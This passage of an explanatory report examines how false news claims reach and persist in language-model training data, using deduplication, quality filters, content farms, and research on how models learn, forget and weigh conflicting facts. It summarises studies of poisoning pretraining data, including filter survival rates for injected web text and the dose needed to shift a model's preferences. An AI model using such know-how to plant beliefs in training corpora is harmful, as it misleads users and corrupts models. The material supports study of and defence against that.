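Deduplication can therefore make a false claim more common relative to the truth. Suppose that 30 newspapers print a wire agency's accurate report on Holt word for word, and that ten farms rewrite it, six of them adding the false claim about a bribe. At first, 34 of the 40 articles are accurate. MinHash keeps one of the 30 identical reports and all ten rewrites, so only five of the remaining 11 articles are accurate. A model that matches the frequencies in its training data would then give the bribe a probability of about 55% instead of 15%.

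FineWeb keeps one document at random from each group of duplicates. If two versions differ only because one dropped the word "allegedly", the software may delete the careful version and keep the other. *WanJuan-CC* (2024), a similar English dataset, removes duplicates, including reprinted articles, and gives priority to the most recent crawl. This favors a newspaper's corrected story over the original, but it also favors a content farm's careless copy if that copy was crawled last.

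### The same page in many snapshots

A page that stays online can appear in dozens of Common Crawl snapshots. Penedo and colleagues first tried to remove duplicates across all 96 at once, starting with the newest. This left four trillion tokens and deleted up to 90% of the oldest snapshots, but models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained on data with no deduplication. When they examined a snapshot from 2013, the 10% of text that had survived was worse than the 90% they had removed, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. Good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later crawls, so this method had deleted them from the old snapshot.

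They deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens before the last filters. As a result, FineWeb can contain the same article many times. Li and colleagues found 118 million state media articles in FineWeb and its multilingual successor, but only 58 million after removing duplicates across the whole collection. An article about Holt that stays online for five years therefore gets more weight than one its publisher deletes after a month, regardless of accuracy. An early snapshot can also preserve an article's first version after the publisher has corrected it.

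Other developers handle duplicates differently. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, removed exact copies across all its snapshots, eliminating 66% of documents. MinHash then removed 24% of the remainder, and a third step cut repeated boilerplate. The MinHash step ran separately on 32 parts of the corpus, so it did not remove near-copies that fell in different parts. The pipeline in *FineWeb2* (2025), the paper on FineWeb's multilingual successor, keeps one document from each group of duplicates across all snapshots, records the group's size, and later uses that size to decide which documents to repeat. This can restore some of the weight of a widely reprinted wire story, but it does not boost a one-off rewrite.

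### Deduplication by meaning

Software that compared meaning instead of wording could catch rewrites. A developer would convert each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then remove documents whose embeddings are very close together. FineWeb's pipeline has no such step. A related task suggests that computing the embeddings would be feasible. Penedo and colleagues ran an embedding model over all of FineWeb to score its pages for educational value, which took 6,000 hours of processing on Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with about 80,000 for the experiments behind the dataset. Comparing the embeddings would require additional processing, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of documents.

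Mistaken matches are a more serious problem. "Holt took a bribe" and "Holt denied taking a bribe" may have very similar embeddings because they are about the same person and event. Independent reports from two newspapers confirming the budget dispute would also look like duplicates, and removing one would discard real evidence. In the example with 30 reprints and ten rewrites, perfect matching by meaning would leave a single article. If the software chose that article at random from the original 40, it would have a 15% chance of being wrong. That is better than MinHash, which leaves 11 articles, six of them wrong, but in that 15% of cases the corpus would contain no true account.

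### What quality filters measure

OpenAI's quality filter for GPT-3 was a classifier trained to recognise text resembling Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) tested a reconstruction of this filter. Among articles from American high-school newspapers, the filter favoured those from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores also did not correspond to the factual reliability of news sources.

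That filter is old, but newer ones do not measure accuracy either. FineWeb's last filters remove a page if, for example, at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, or at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Penedo and colleagues chose these rules by training small models on the filtered text and testing them on common sense and general knowledge. None of the tests measured whether a model gets the news right. An invented story about Holt and a bribe, written in ordinary paragraphs, would pass these filters.

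FineWeb-Edu keeps only the FineWeb pages that a classifier scored at least 3 on a scale from 0 to 5 for educational value at school level. The classifier, which takes less compute to run than Llama 3, was trained to imitate Llama 3's ratings of 460,000 pages. The filter left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. The selection contains less text about entertainment, business and law, so it probably drops much local news, both true and false.

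*FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) used a language model to judge individual lines of web pages. Lines such as menus, copyright notices and computer code count as low quality, while the text of news articles counts as high quality. This improves on crude rules such as deleting every line that mentions "javascript", but a false sentence in a clean news story still counts as high quality.

News is too common on the web for most developers to ignore it. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) found that home pages, news articles and blogs together make up more than 65% of crawled documents. Some developers reduce the amount of news they use. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) reports that the Chinese model's developers cut back on advertising and "low-value news" and removed all text that scored below 0.6 out of 1 on a quality classifier. Lifestyle, entertainment and sports news had made up a large part of the web data they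 sampled. This filtering could remove many content farms' celebrity stories, but it selects by subject and style, so a rewrite about a mayor's resignation may pass as serious political news.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) shows that filters can remove obvious junk yet keep plausible errors. Some website owners run software that traps AI crawlers in a maze of generated pages, and a reconstruction of FineWeb's pipeline kept only 3% of the maze pages in Common Crawl's archive. However, a filter for programming data kept 93.6% of a supply of deliberately faulty code, even though an audit found defects in about two-thirds of the samples. A false news story is more like the faulty code than the maze pages, because it looks normal and a filter would have to check its content to find the fault. The paper recommends checking correctness or where the text came from.

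Checking the source is the easier option. *CRED-1* (2026) merges two public lists into one open dataset of 2,672 domains with credibility labels, and a developer could add it to a blocklist in an afternoon. But Manach's list of AI-written news sites is several times as long, and a farm can register a new domain at any time. For a publication that was sold, such as *Space Daily*, the developer would have to block the pages published after the sale and keep the earlier ones. A developer could instead keep all the text and label each document with its source.

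### Content farms in finished corpora

Content-farm text can remain in a corpus after filtering. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) had an AI agent search the Slovak part of FineWeb2 for systematic faults. In each of three runs, the agent found a network of machine-generated pages spread over 2,851 addresses on two free hosting services. The network accounted for 1.4 million documents, or 5.3% of the Slovak corpus, and for 12.3% of its words because the pages were long. It barely existed before 2022 but made up 38.7% of the documents from one crawl in 2023.

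The pages had passed every filter in the pipeline. They read as Slovak, and MinHash had found essentially no near-copies of them. Stricter settings for language and duplication would still have kept 86.6% of them. A native speaker who did not know where the pages came from rejected 14 of a sample of 19, compared with about 8% of randomly chosen pages. The other five suggest that the count includes some acceptable pages. The speaker judged language and usefulness, not truth, and the researchers did not report how many pages rewrote news or named real people.

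*The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) reports similar evidence for other Slavic languages, from a manual review of the 250 most frequent domains in several South Slavic corpora. Low-quality or automatically generated sites among these domains held 15% of all texts in the 2024 crawl, compared with 1% in the crawls of 2021 and 2022. The reviewers removed these sites, but a manual review cannot cover millions of domains.

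One farm's 1.4 million documents would be a small fraction of the billions in an English corpus, though they could still include much of the text about a minor official. A politician in Slovakia is at greater risk, because even national figures there have less text about them and a single operator can produce a noticeable part of the Slovak-language web.

### The chance of surviving every step

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether propagandists could reach training data through text that outsiders add to other people's web pages, such as reader comments. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted test text into stored copies of pages from Common Crawl and ran the software behind Olmo 3's training data on them. About 3.4% of pages had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted text, and 5.5%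 of the pages where it remained passed the later filters. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13% of all pages. For comparison, Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of the documents in the same corpus. Deduplication did not change the result, and pages with their original comments passed the filters at a similar rate, 7.2%.

A content farm publishes on its own site, and its article is the main text of the page, which extraction is designed to keep. Whether the article reaches the training data depends mostly on the later filters. In Graf and colleagues' test, 28.8% of pages passed the general rules, 40.4% of those passed the English-language check and 47.1% of those passed the quality classifier. An English article would nearly always pass the language check, so the other two rates suggest that roughly one in seven would get through. This estimate is rough because pages with comments differ from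 news articles and other developers use different filters.

If filters keep one article in seven regardless of truth, the proportions of true and false articles hardly change for someone with thousands of articles, but they can change a lot by chance for someone with ten. Suppose again that seven articles give the true reason for Holt's resignation and three give the bribe, and that each has an independent one-in-seven chance of surviving. There is a 42% chance that only true versions remain, a 24% chance that both kinds do, and a 21% chance that nothing does. In the remaining 13% of cases, the corpus contains only the bribe story, even though most of the published articles were right.

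Some developers also have a language model rewrite the filtered text before training. Graf and colleagues found that such rewriting removed crude attacks, such as strings of nonsense, but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's opinions. A false news story would probably survive at least as well, since it looks like ordinary information. The rewriting model could also add its own errors, as a content farm's software does.

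Graf and colleagues then trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included small amounts of material favouring one carmaker over a rival. Without this material, the largest model preferred the favoured carmaker in 52.5% of test comparisons. The figure rose to 63.7% when the material made up 0.001% of the training tokens, and to 71.2% at 0.01%. Further training to follow instructions removed most of the effect, leaving the largest model with a shift of only two or three percentage points. A model's opinion of two carmakers is also easier to change than its belief in a fact that many articles confirm, and production models are far larger than the ones tested.

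## How repetition and rewording make a claim easy to recall

Suppose some of the rewrites accusing Mayor Holt of taking a bribe survive the filters, and nothing else in the corpus explains the resignation. A model trained on this corpus may still fail to output the bribery explanation when asked why Holt resigned, because models often fail to retain a claim from a single exposure (one occurrence in the training text). Training treats true and false sentences alike, so experiments with true or invented facts also help show how many exposures a model needs to retain a false claim.

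### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each trivia question. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of the questions right when about ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents.

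The count of relevant documents includes some that mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When the researchers checked one document for each of 300 questions, only 33% contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Rare facts might also be harder for reasons unrelated to frequency. To test this, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on questions with few, because the first model had mostly failed on those too.

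A stricter count of supporting documents shows the same pattern in newer models. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) tested nanochat, a family of small open models trained entirely on FineWeb-Edu. For each question, they searched the corpus for the 100 best-matching documents, kept those that contained the answer, and had another language model check whether the passage actually answered the question. They grouped the questions by how many documents passed (1–5, 6–20, 21–50, or more than 50). In models with about two billion parameters, accuracy more than doubled from the lowest group to the highest.

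On a set of real Google queries, one of these models answered 19.6% of the questions that had at least one supporting document and 0.8% of those that had none. The versions with 561 million parameters got almost nothing right, and they did not improve when a fact appeared more often. Repetition seems to help only when a model is large enough to store the fact.

### Model size and topic frequency

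Developers of the largest current models keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't count how many documents in it cover a topic. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) instead approximated each topic's frequency by counting the works about it in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research. They asked 38 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and collected 8,913 references. Software checked whether each reference existed and had the right details, and another model judged whether it was relevant.

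Sixteen of the models were "dense", which means that they use all their parameters for every token, and had known sizes. For these, the quality of the references, on a scale from 0 to 1, followed an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic. The curve is nearly flat at the bottom, where a model recalls almost nothing, and again at the top, where it already gets nearly everything right. The formula gives these values:

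| Model size | 100 works on the topic | 10,000 works | 1,000,000 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Ten times as many works on a topic help a model about as much as doubling its size. A model with ten times the parameters can therefore do equally well on a topic with less than a thousandth of the literature. Larger models need fewer exposures to learn a claim, including a false one, so a rewrite that had no effect on a small model may be enough for a large one to recall the claim.

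The largest models still have gaps. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works.

Models of different sizes also fail in different ways. Llama 3.2, with one billion parameters, gave nine references for political science, and eight of them were the same book with different years. Larger models more often recalled a real paper but got a detail wrong. A model that has only partly learned the facts about a politician might make the same kind of error, giving the right party but the wrong year of resignation.

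Model size and topic frequency together explain 60% of the variation in quality among the 16 models, and size alone explains 42%. The study is observational, and it counts papers about a topic, which is very different from counting articles that repeat one claim. In a check closer to the level of individual claims, the references that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations at eight billion parameters but 806 at 405 billion, so the larger model could recall less-cited papers. News about people may follow a different curve, but the direction of these results agrees with the direct counts by Kandpal and colleagues and by Gu and colleagues.

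### Why one repeated text is often not enough

A document count doesn't distinguish 20 identical copies from 20 rewrites. To study the two separately, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and trained small models from scratch on their biographies. Each six-sentence biography gave the person's date of birth, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

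With one fixed text per person, the model could complete the biographies almost perfectly. One version went over them 540 times. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the questions about the people in the test half, and most of those were about dates of birth, which always came directly after the name. Larger models and more passes did not solve the problem. Changing the text did:

| Training text for each person | Questions answered correctly |
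|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five reworded biographies, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| One set of sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five reworded biographies, with the facts in different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict each fact from the model's internal values at different points in a biography. When the model had learned from a single text, the classifier could rarely identify the employer until the words just before its name. The model had tied the employer to everything before it, such as the date of birth and the university. A question like "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" contains none of those cues, so the model could not answer it.

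After the model was trained on varied texts, the classifier could identify nearly all six facts before the biography stated any of them. When wording and order keep changing, the person's name is the most reliable cue, and the model attaches the facts to it.

A hundred copies of one article about Holt might teach the model only to complete that article's sentences, without leading it to believe the claim about the bribe. Twenty rewrites make the model more likely to mention the bribe when someone asks why Holt left office or requests a short biography.

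Two of Allen-Zhu and Li's other experiments suggest that production models depend less on rewording than the 9.7% implies. In the first, the researchers mixed questions and answers about half of the people into the original training. The model then correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, though it had seen only one biography of each person. In the second, they added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies. Accuracy on the people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies had not changed. With more natural biographies, written by a Llama model, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding a general collection of Wikipedia articles and books did not help, so the extra text had to be of a similar kind.

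Real corpora contain many questions and answers and a lot of varied text about famous people. Coverage of presidents may therefore teach a model to associate facts with politicians' names in general, which would make it easier for the model to learn claims about a mayor from a few articles, including false claims.

### Rewrites supply the variety

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, rewording, reordering and translating the biographies all improved accuracy. Translating them into French, for example, raised it to about 40%. The researchers recommend that developers use a small model to rewrite rare but important facts before training. The small model doesn't need to have been trained on the facts. Content farms do much the same rewriting for any claim in the articles they copy.

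Varied wording also makes true claims easier for the model to recall, such as the name of Holt's town if 20 rewrites all give it correctly. Among false claims, it mainly helps errors that many rewrites share, because a scattered error may reach the model in only one wording.

Deduplication rarely catches thorough rewrites, so it does little to reduce this variety of wording. It does remove some reprints of accurate wire reports, which would have shown the model the true account more often, but in the same words.

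### Learning in stages

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked what happens during training on invented biographies like these. They always tested the model on wordings that it had not seen for that person, so memorised sentences could not raise its score. Learning went through three stages:

1. The model quickly learned general patterns, such as which birthplaces are common, without linking any of them to a particular person.
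2. Its performance then stayed flat for a long time, at the level of a perfect guesser that knows nothing about individuals. The flat period grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.
3. The model began to learn which facts belonged to which person, and its accuracy rose.

During the flat period, the model was learning to use the person's name when predicting a fact. Models do this through attention, which draws information from earlier tokens. When the researchers imposed the attention patterns of a model that had completed the second stage on a new model, the flat period disappeared.

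Uneven data also shortened this period. When some people appeared much more often than others, the model had more chances to learn from the same names and developed the looking-back mechanism sooner. This partly explains why celebrities helped in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. But uneven data slowed the third stage for the people who appeared least. News coverage is extremely uneven, so a model would probably learn about presidents early and minor officials late or not at all. The models in this experiment had only about 44 million parameters and trained only on biographies. The researchers suspect that similar stages occur with ordinary text, but did not test this.

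As soon as the models began to learn facts about people in the training data, they also began to make confident false predictions about people who were not in it. Their confidence was lower than for people they had learned about, but it was still far too high. A chatbot could therefore accuse Holt of something that appeared in no article, so a false answer alone does not prove that a content farm was responsible.

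When Zucchet and colleagues trained a finished model on new individuals, within a few hundred steps it lost much of its knowledge of the people in its original training data, and it learned little about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old data helped only partly. A developer who tried, after the main training, to teach a model the true reason for Holt's resignation could face the same problem.

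### Forgetting between exposures

When a model trains on other text, it also loses part of what it has learned. Chang, Park and colleagues measured this loss in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), using the one- and seven-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3. They resumed training from three saved stages, the last after 1.5 trillion tokens, and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either as identical copies or reworded each time.

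Each exposure made the facts in the passage noticeably more probable, and then the gain faded. The seven-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the smaller one, but the model did not become better at picking up facts as its training progressed. If R is the share of the gain that remains, the loss between steps t₁ and t₂ was roughly

ΔR ≈ −a log(t₂ / t₁)

Under this formula, each doubling of the time since the last exposure removes the same share of the original gain. Most of the loss therefore comes early, and a claim that can still be recalled after a while fades slowly.

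Identical copies produced a larger gain at first, but the model forgot them faster, and by the end the two methods had reached a similar level. The difference in forgetting was modest. On reworded test sentences, the constant a was 0.24 for identical copies and 0.20 for rewordings at the earliest stage, but 0.21 for both at the latest. This effect is much weaker than the jump from 9.7% to 96.6%, partly because completing a reworded sentence is easier than answering a question. But OLMo had also trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of varied text, which fits the finding that celebrities make single texts more useful. Rewording probably helps recall less in a production model than the invented biographies suggest.

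Chang and colleagues infer that a fact has a "learnability threshold". If each gain disappears before the next exposure, the model never learns the fact, however long it trains. Developers usually shuffle their documents, so 20 articles about Holt in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would be about 750 billion tokens apart on average, whereas the inserted passages recurred after less than one billion tokens.

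Holt may still be at risk. The researchers calculated the threshold by extending their curves, and they say that the true value varies, for instance with the number of related facts in the corpus. Other articles about the town's budget or its council could help a model retain part of the story. Nanochat also answered some questions that only one to five documents supported, although its corpus was much smaller. What a model learns from an article near the end of training also has little time to fade.

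### What models know about real people

In 2023, a test called FActScore split biographies written by ChatGPT into single claims and checked each one. Only 58% of the claims had support, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026). This average doesn't show how accuracy varies with a person's prominence.

Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, compared 100 well-known people with 100 lesser-known ones, measuring prominence by Wikipedia page views, article length and number of languages. The study tested 15 models on five basic facts about each person, such as occupation and place of birth. To pass, a model had to rate the true answer above 100 false ones in all 11 wordings of a statement, which is close to this report's standard for belief.

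Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters, passed for 38.8% of the facts about well-known people and 22.4% of those about lesser-known people. Every model did better on the well-known people. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, failed on every fact for 46 of the 100 lesser-known people and 13 of the well-known ones. The strict standard accounts for much of the failure, because Llama's rate for well-known people was above 80% when one successful wording was enough. Larger models did not always do better on lesser-known people, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama passed for only 18.7% of their facts. Everyone in the sample had an entry in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, so facts about a typical town councillor are probably even harder to recall.

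Models' recall of politicians is similarly uneven. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) describes a test in which models received only the names of the parliament's members. The models' reasoning mentioned the correct political group for a significant share of the members, but not for all, even though these are national-level figures with regular press coverage. Some groups had a larger share of "known" politicians than others.

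A newer model may refuse to answer questions about someone it has learned little about. In *mimeo* (2026), a study of software that turns experts' public writings into instructions for AI agents, the model declined to identify three less famous researchers in 30% to 90% of attempts, but declined in at most 10% for four famous experts. Seven people are far too few for a general rule, but refusals matter for Holt because a model that declines to answer does not repeat the bribery claim.

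When a model selects which facts to give, its accuracy can stay level even if it knows much less about obscure people. This may explain a result that seems to contradict the points above. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examined a large set of facts that researchers had obtained from GPT-4.1 by asking about one subject, then about the people and things mentioned in the answers, and so on. About 75% of the facts were true, and accuracy did not fall significantly as the questions moved on to more obscure subjects. But GPT-4.1 had named those subjects itself and could select which facts to give, so a mayor it had never learned about would be unlikely to come up.

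### Twenty rewrites about a president and a mayor

Suppose a head of state appears in 100,000 articles in the corpus and Holt appears in 12, and a content farm adds 20 rewrites about each. The rewrites then make up 0.02% of the articles about the head of state and 62.5% of those about Holt.

If the rewrites repeat a claim that other articles already make, their effect depends on how many of those articles exist. At the rate that Kandpal and colleagues found for BLOOM, 20 more articles would raise accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points if 10,000 already linked the head of state to a claim, but by about five points if only ten linked Holt to one. These figures extend an average over trivia questions from an old model, so only the contrast between them is informative.

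A newly invented bribe is different, because the model starts with no exposures to the claim for either politician and ends up with 20 for each. It might even learn the claim about the head of state more easily, since it already attaches many facts to that name. The amount of other text protects the head of state. When a user asks for a short biography, the model can draw on elections, laws and wars that appear in thousands of articles, so it would rarely mention the bribe. Some of those articles may also contradict the claim, though how a model resolves such a conflict is a separate matter. Most of the available text about Holt would mention the bribe, and a biography that left it out would have little else to include.

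The rewrites could also make Holt recognisable to a model, because they repeat the mayor's name, town and office along with the accusation, in many different wordings. A model trained on only the 12 original articles might have given no answer when asked who Holt was, but one trained on 32 articles might answer, and the bribe would be among the facts it had learned.

If about one article in seven survives the filters, a farm would have to publish around 140 articles to get these 20 rewrites into the corpus. Manach has seen more than that published under one byline in a day.

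## What a model learns when true and false versions conflict

Suppose the corpus contains both the true reason for Mayor Holt's resignation and a false one, each in enough articles for a model to learn it. The model divides its probability between them. Training does not directly favour true statements, so the model usually gives more probability to the version that appears more often. Accuracy has some indirect advantages, because careless rewriters tend to make different mistakes and true statements usually agree with one another. In experiments these advantages are modest, and they mostly disappear when many texts repeat the same falsehood.

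### Why training leads to frequency matching

Frequency matching minimises the loss for any number of versions, not only for two. Let qᵢ be the share of the relevant text that gives version i, and pᵢ the probability that the model gives it. The average loss is

−Σ qᵢ log pᵢ = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ + Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The first sum on the right depends only on the text, so no change to the model can reduce it. The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the shares in the text. It is never negative and reaches zero only when pᵢ equals qᵢ for every version. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) uses this argument to prove that only the text's distribution minimises the loss. *LLM Biases* (2026) derives the same result from counts of what followed each context in the training data.

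The training loss does not measure whether a claim is true, so the same articles would produce the same model if Holt had taken a bribe and the budget dispute were made up.

A real model only approximates this ideal. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that an exact match would require a prohibitive amount of training data, and that a model would make errors even if its corpus had none. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the paper predicts that a newly trained model will invent answers at a rate at least equal to the share of those facts that appear only once in the corpus. Errors in the corpus add to this. The paper also notes that later training on people's ratings has made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But a rater can recognise a famous conspiracy theory much more easily than a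 wrong explanation of why a small-town mayor resigned.

### Ten accurate articles against forty false ones

Suppose that 50 articles explain Holt's resignation. Ten give the budget dispute and 40 give some other reason. A model that matches frequencies gives the truth a probability of 10/50, or 0.2, however the false articles divide. The division matters because it determines how strong each rival is:

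| False versions among the 40 articles | Probability of the truth | Probability of each false version | Most probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, in all 40 articles | 0.2 | 0.8 | False |
| Four, in ten articles each | 0.2 | 0.2 | Tie |
| Eight, in five articles each | 0.2 | 0.1 | True |
| 40, in one article each | 0.2 | 0.02 | True |

The true version is the most probable as long as no single false version appears in ten or more articles. A little copying is enough to change that. If 11 of the 40 articles repeat the bribe claim and the other 29 each contain a different mistake, the bribe claim becomes the most probable version, with a probability of 0.22.

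Chatbots often favour the most probable continuation, so it matters whether the top answer is true. At a temperature of 1, a model gives each answer in proportion to its probability, so it would be wrong 80% of the time in every row of the table. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. If each reason is a single token, the chance of a true answer rises from 20% to about 71% when all 40 errors differ, and falls to about 6% when they are all the same.

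The same arithmetic can mislead researchers. A common test of whether a model favors the truth compares the probability it gives the true statement with the probability it gives one false alternative. In the last row of the table, the true statement would be ten times as probable as any single false one. The model would appear to favor accuracy, although it had only matched the frequencies in its training text.

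### Contradictory answers to the same problem

For the main experiments in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, such as factoring expressions and solving equations. Each problem appeared twice with step-by-step working, once correct and once wrong. In one corpus, the wrong version contained a random mistake. In another, every wrong answer to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c. Krestnikov calls these coherent errors.

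For each problem, a program listed all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced, 12 on average in the random corpus. Krestnikov then calculated the correct answer's share of the combined probability:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

Right and wrong answers were equally common, so a model that matches frequencies scores exactly 50%. It scores the same even if it has not learned which wrong answer was in its training data and spreads the other half of its probability over a dozen possible ones. A pairwise test, which compares the correct answer with one wrong answer, would count that spreading as a preference for the truth.

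| Parameters | Random errors: correct answer's share | Random errors: pairwise comparisons won by the correct answer | Coherent errors: correct answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

Among these models, only the largest showed a preference for the correct answer over random errors, and the pairwise test overstated its lead over chance about fourfold. Small models put much of their probability on answers that never occurred in training, so their low shares for the correct answer do not mean that they preferred mistakes. In a related corpus with no errors, the correct answer's share was 99.7% for the largest model but 64.1% for the smallest.

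No model preferred the truth over coherent errors. The shares fall slightly below 50% because the false answers were a little shorter on average, and models tend to give shorter strings more probability. Among answers of equal length, the largest model's share was 49.3%. A second corpus, in which each problem had either a right or a wrong answer, gave almost the same results at 86 million parameters, with shares of 59.4% against random errors and 50.1% against coherent ones.

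Krestnikov also varied how common the errors were. With four random errors for every correct answer, as in the example of 40 scattered errors and ten accurate articles, frequency matching predicts a 20% probability for the correct answer. The 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%, or 31.4% when only answers of equal length counted. This result comes from two training runs, but it suggests that when errors are scattered, a model can give the truth a higher probability than its frequency in the training data, though still less than half.

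When the errors were coherent, the models favored the answer that appeared more often in training. The smallest models ranked the false answer above the correct one in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training examples were false, in 85% when 70% were false, and in 90% when 80% were false. A pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one false answer. An ideal frequency-matching model would rank the false answer first in every pair at all three ratios. The rate probably rose from 72% to 90% because a larger majority makes it harder for a tiny model's other inaccuracies to reverse the order.

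These differences also affect what a model writes. When the 86-million-parameter models attempted new problems by always choosing the most probable token, those trained with random errors got 52.8% right, and those trained with coherent errors got 35.5%.

### Errors that follow a pattern

A further experiment tested whether it matters if a model can predict the error. Krestnikov trained models with 418 million to about three billion parameters on arithmetic problems and scored them all against the same kind of list of wrong answers. The only intended difference was how the wrong answers in the corpus were chosen. When the choice was random, the correct answer's share was between 54% and 57%. When the choice depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, a pattern the models could learn, the share fell to between 43% and 45%. Patterns that involved two or three digits were harder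 to learn and gave shares just below 50%.

In a 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer still held about 65% of the probability against the one wrong answer used in the corpus, so it would be too strong to say that the models had adopted the predictable errors. The low share may mean that the models assigned less probability to the correct answer and spread the rest over other wrong ones. The corpora also contained different problems, so some may have been easier to learn.

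The earlier version of the paper went further and proposed that models prefer truth because a true system is easier to compress, meaning that a shorter description can generate all its answers. If so, a model should find a more complicated set of false rules easier to reject. Pairwise tests seemed to support this, since the correct answer's success rate rose from 47% to 79% when the corpus used two false rules instead of one. But its share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, because the second rule had only split the false answers' share in two. Making a single false rule more complicated produced a similarly misleading result.

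Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claims that preference for the truth grows with the complexity of the false system, that coherent errors push that preference below chance, and that models of every size prefer correct answers. One result remains unexplained. When a false rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct, models still favored the truth, at 55.6% for 86 million parameters.

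### From mathematics to news

A coherent error in these experiments is a rule that applies to many problems. A model that learns to expand a(b + c) as ab + c can use the rule on thousands of examples, and each example reinforces it. "Holt took a bribe" is an isolated claim. Forty articles can repeat it, but learning it does not help a model predict why any other mayor resigned.

Correct answers to equations also differ from true statements in news. A model can work out the answer to an equation from rules it has learned elsewhere in the corpus, but it has to memorise a random mistake. This may be why the model in the random condition favoured the correct answer more than its frequency would predict. No such rules give the reason Holt resigned, so a model has to memorise the true reason as well as the false ones. The nine-point advantage might therefore be smaller for news, or absent.

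The results on frequency are likely to carry over better, since they require only that one version of a claim be more common than the other. Krestnikov found some support for this in ordinary text, using 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. Half of the training text was unchanged, and in the other half each name was consistently replaced, so that every "France" became "Japan". The models favoured the original paragraph in only 46% to 49% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected from frequency alone. However, these changes also followed a rule across the corpus, and the models were far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots.

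Some errors in rewrites follow a pattern, such as the tendency of many language models to strengthen cautious claims. A model could learn this tendency as well as the individual false claims. True and false versions can also differ consistently in style, and *Formality is Favored* (2024) found that the style of conflicting biographies affected which one a model learned.

### False text added to a trained model

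Unlike the mathematical models, which started with no knowledge, a model that a developer updates with recent web text has already learned many facts. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) simulated such an update with four Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They chose 52 well-known facts, such as the capital of France, and gave each a plausible false answer, such as Marseille. The training text repeated the true and false answers in the style of news articles, forum posts, encyclopedias and other sources, and the share of false text varied.

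| Share of the new text that was false | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

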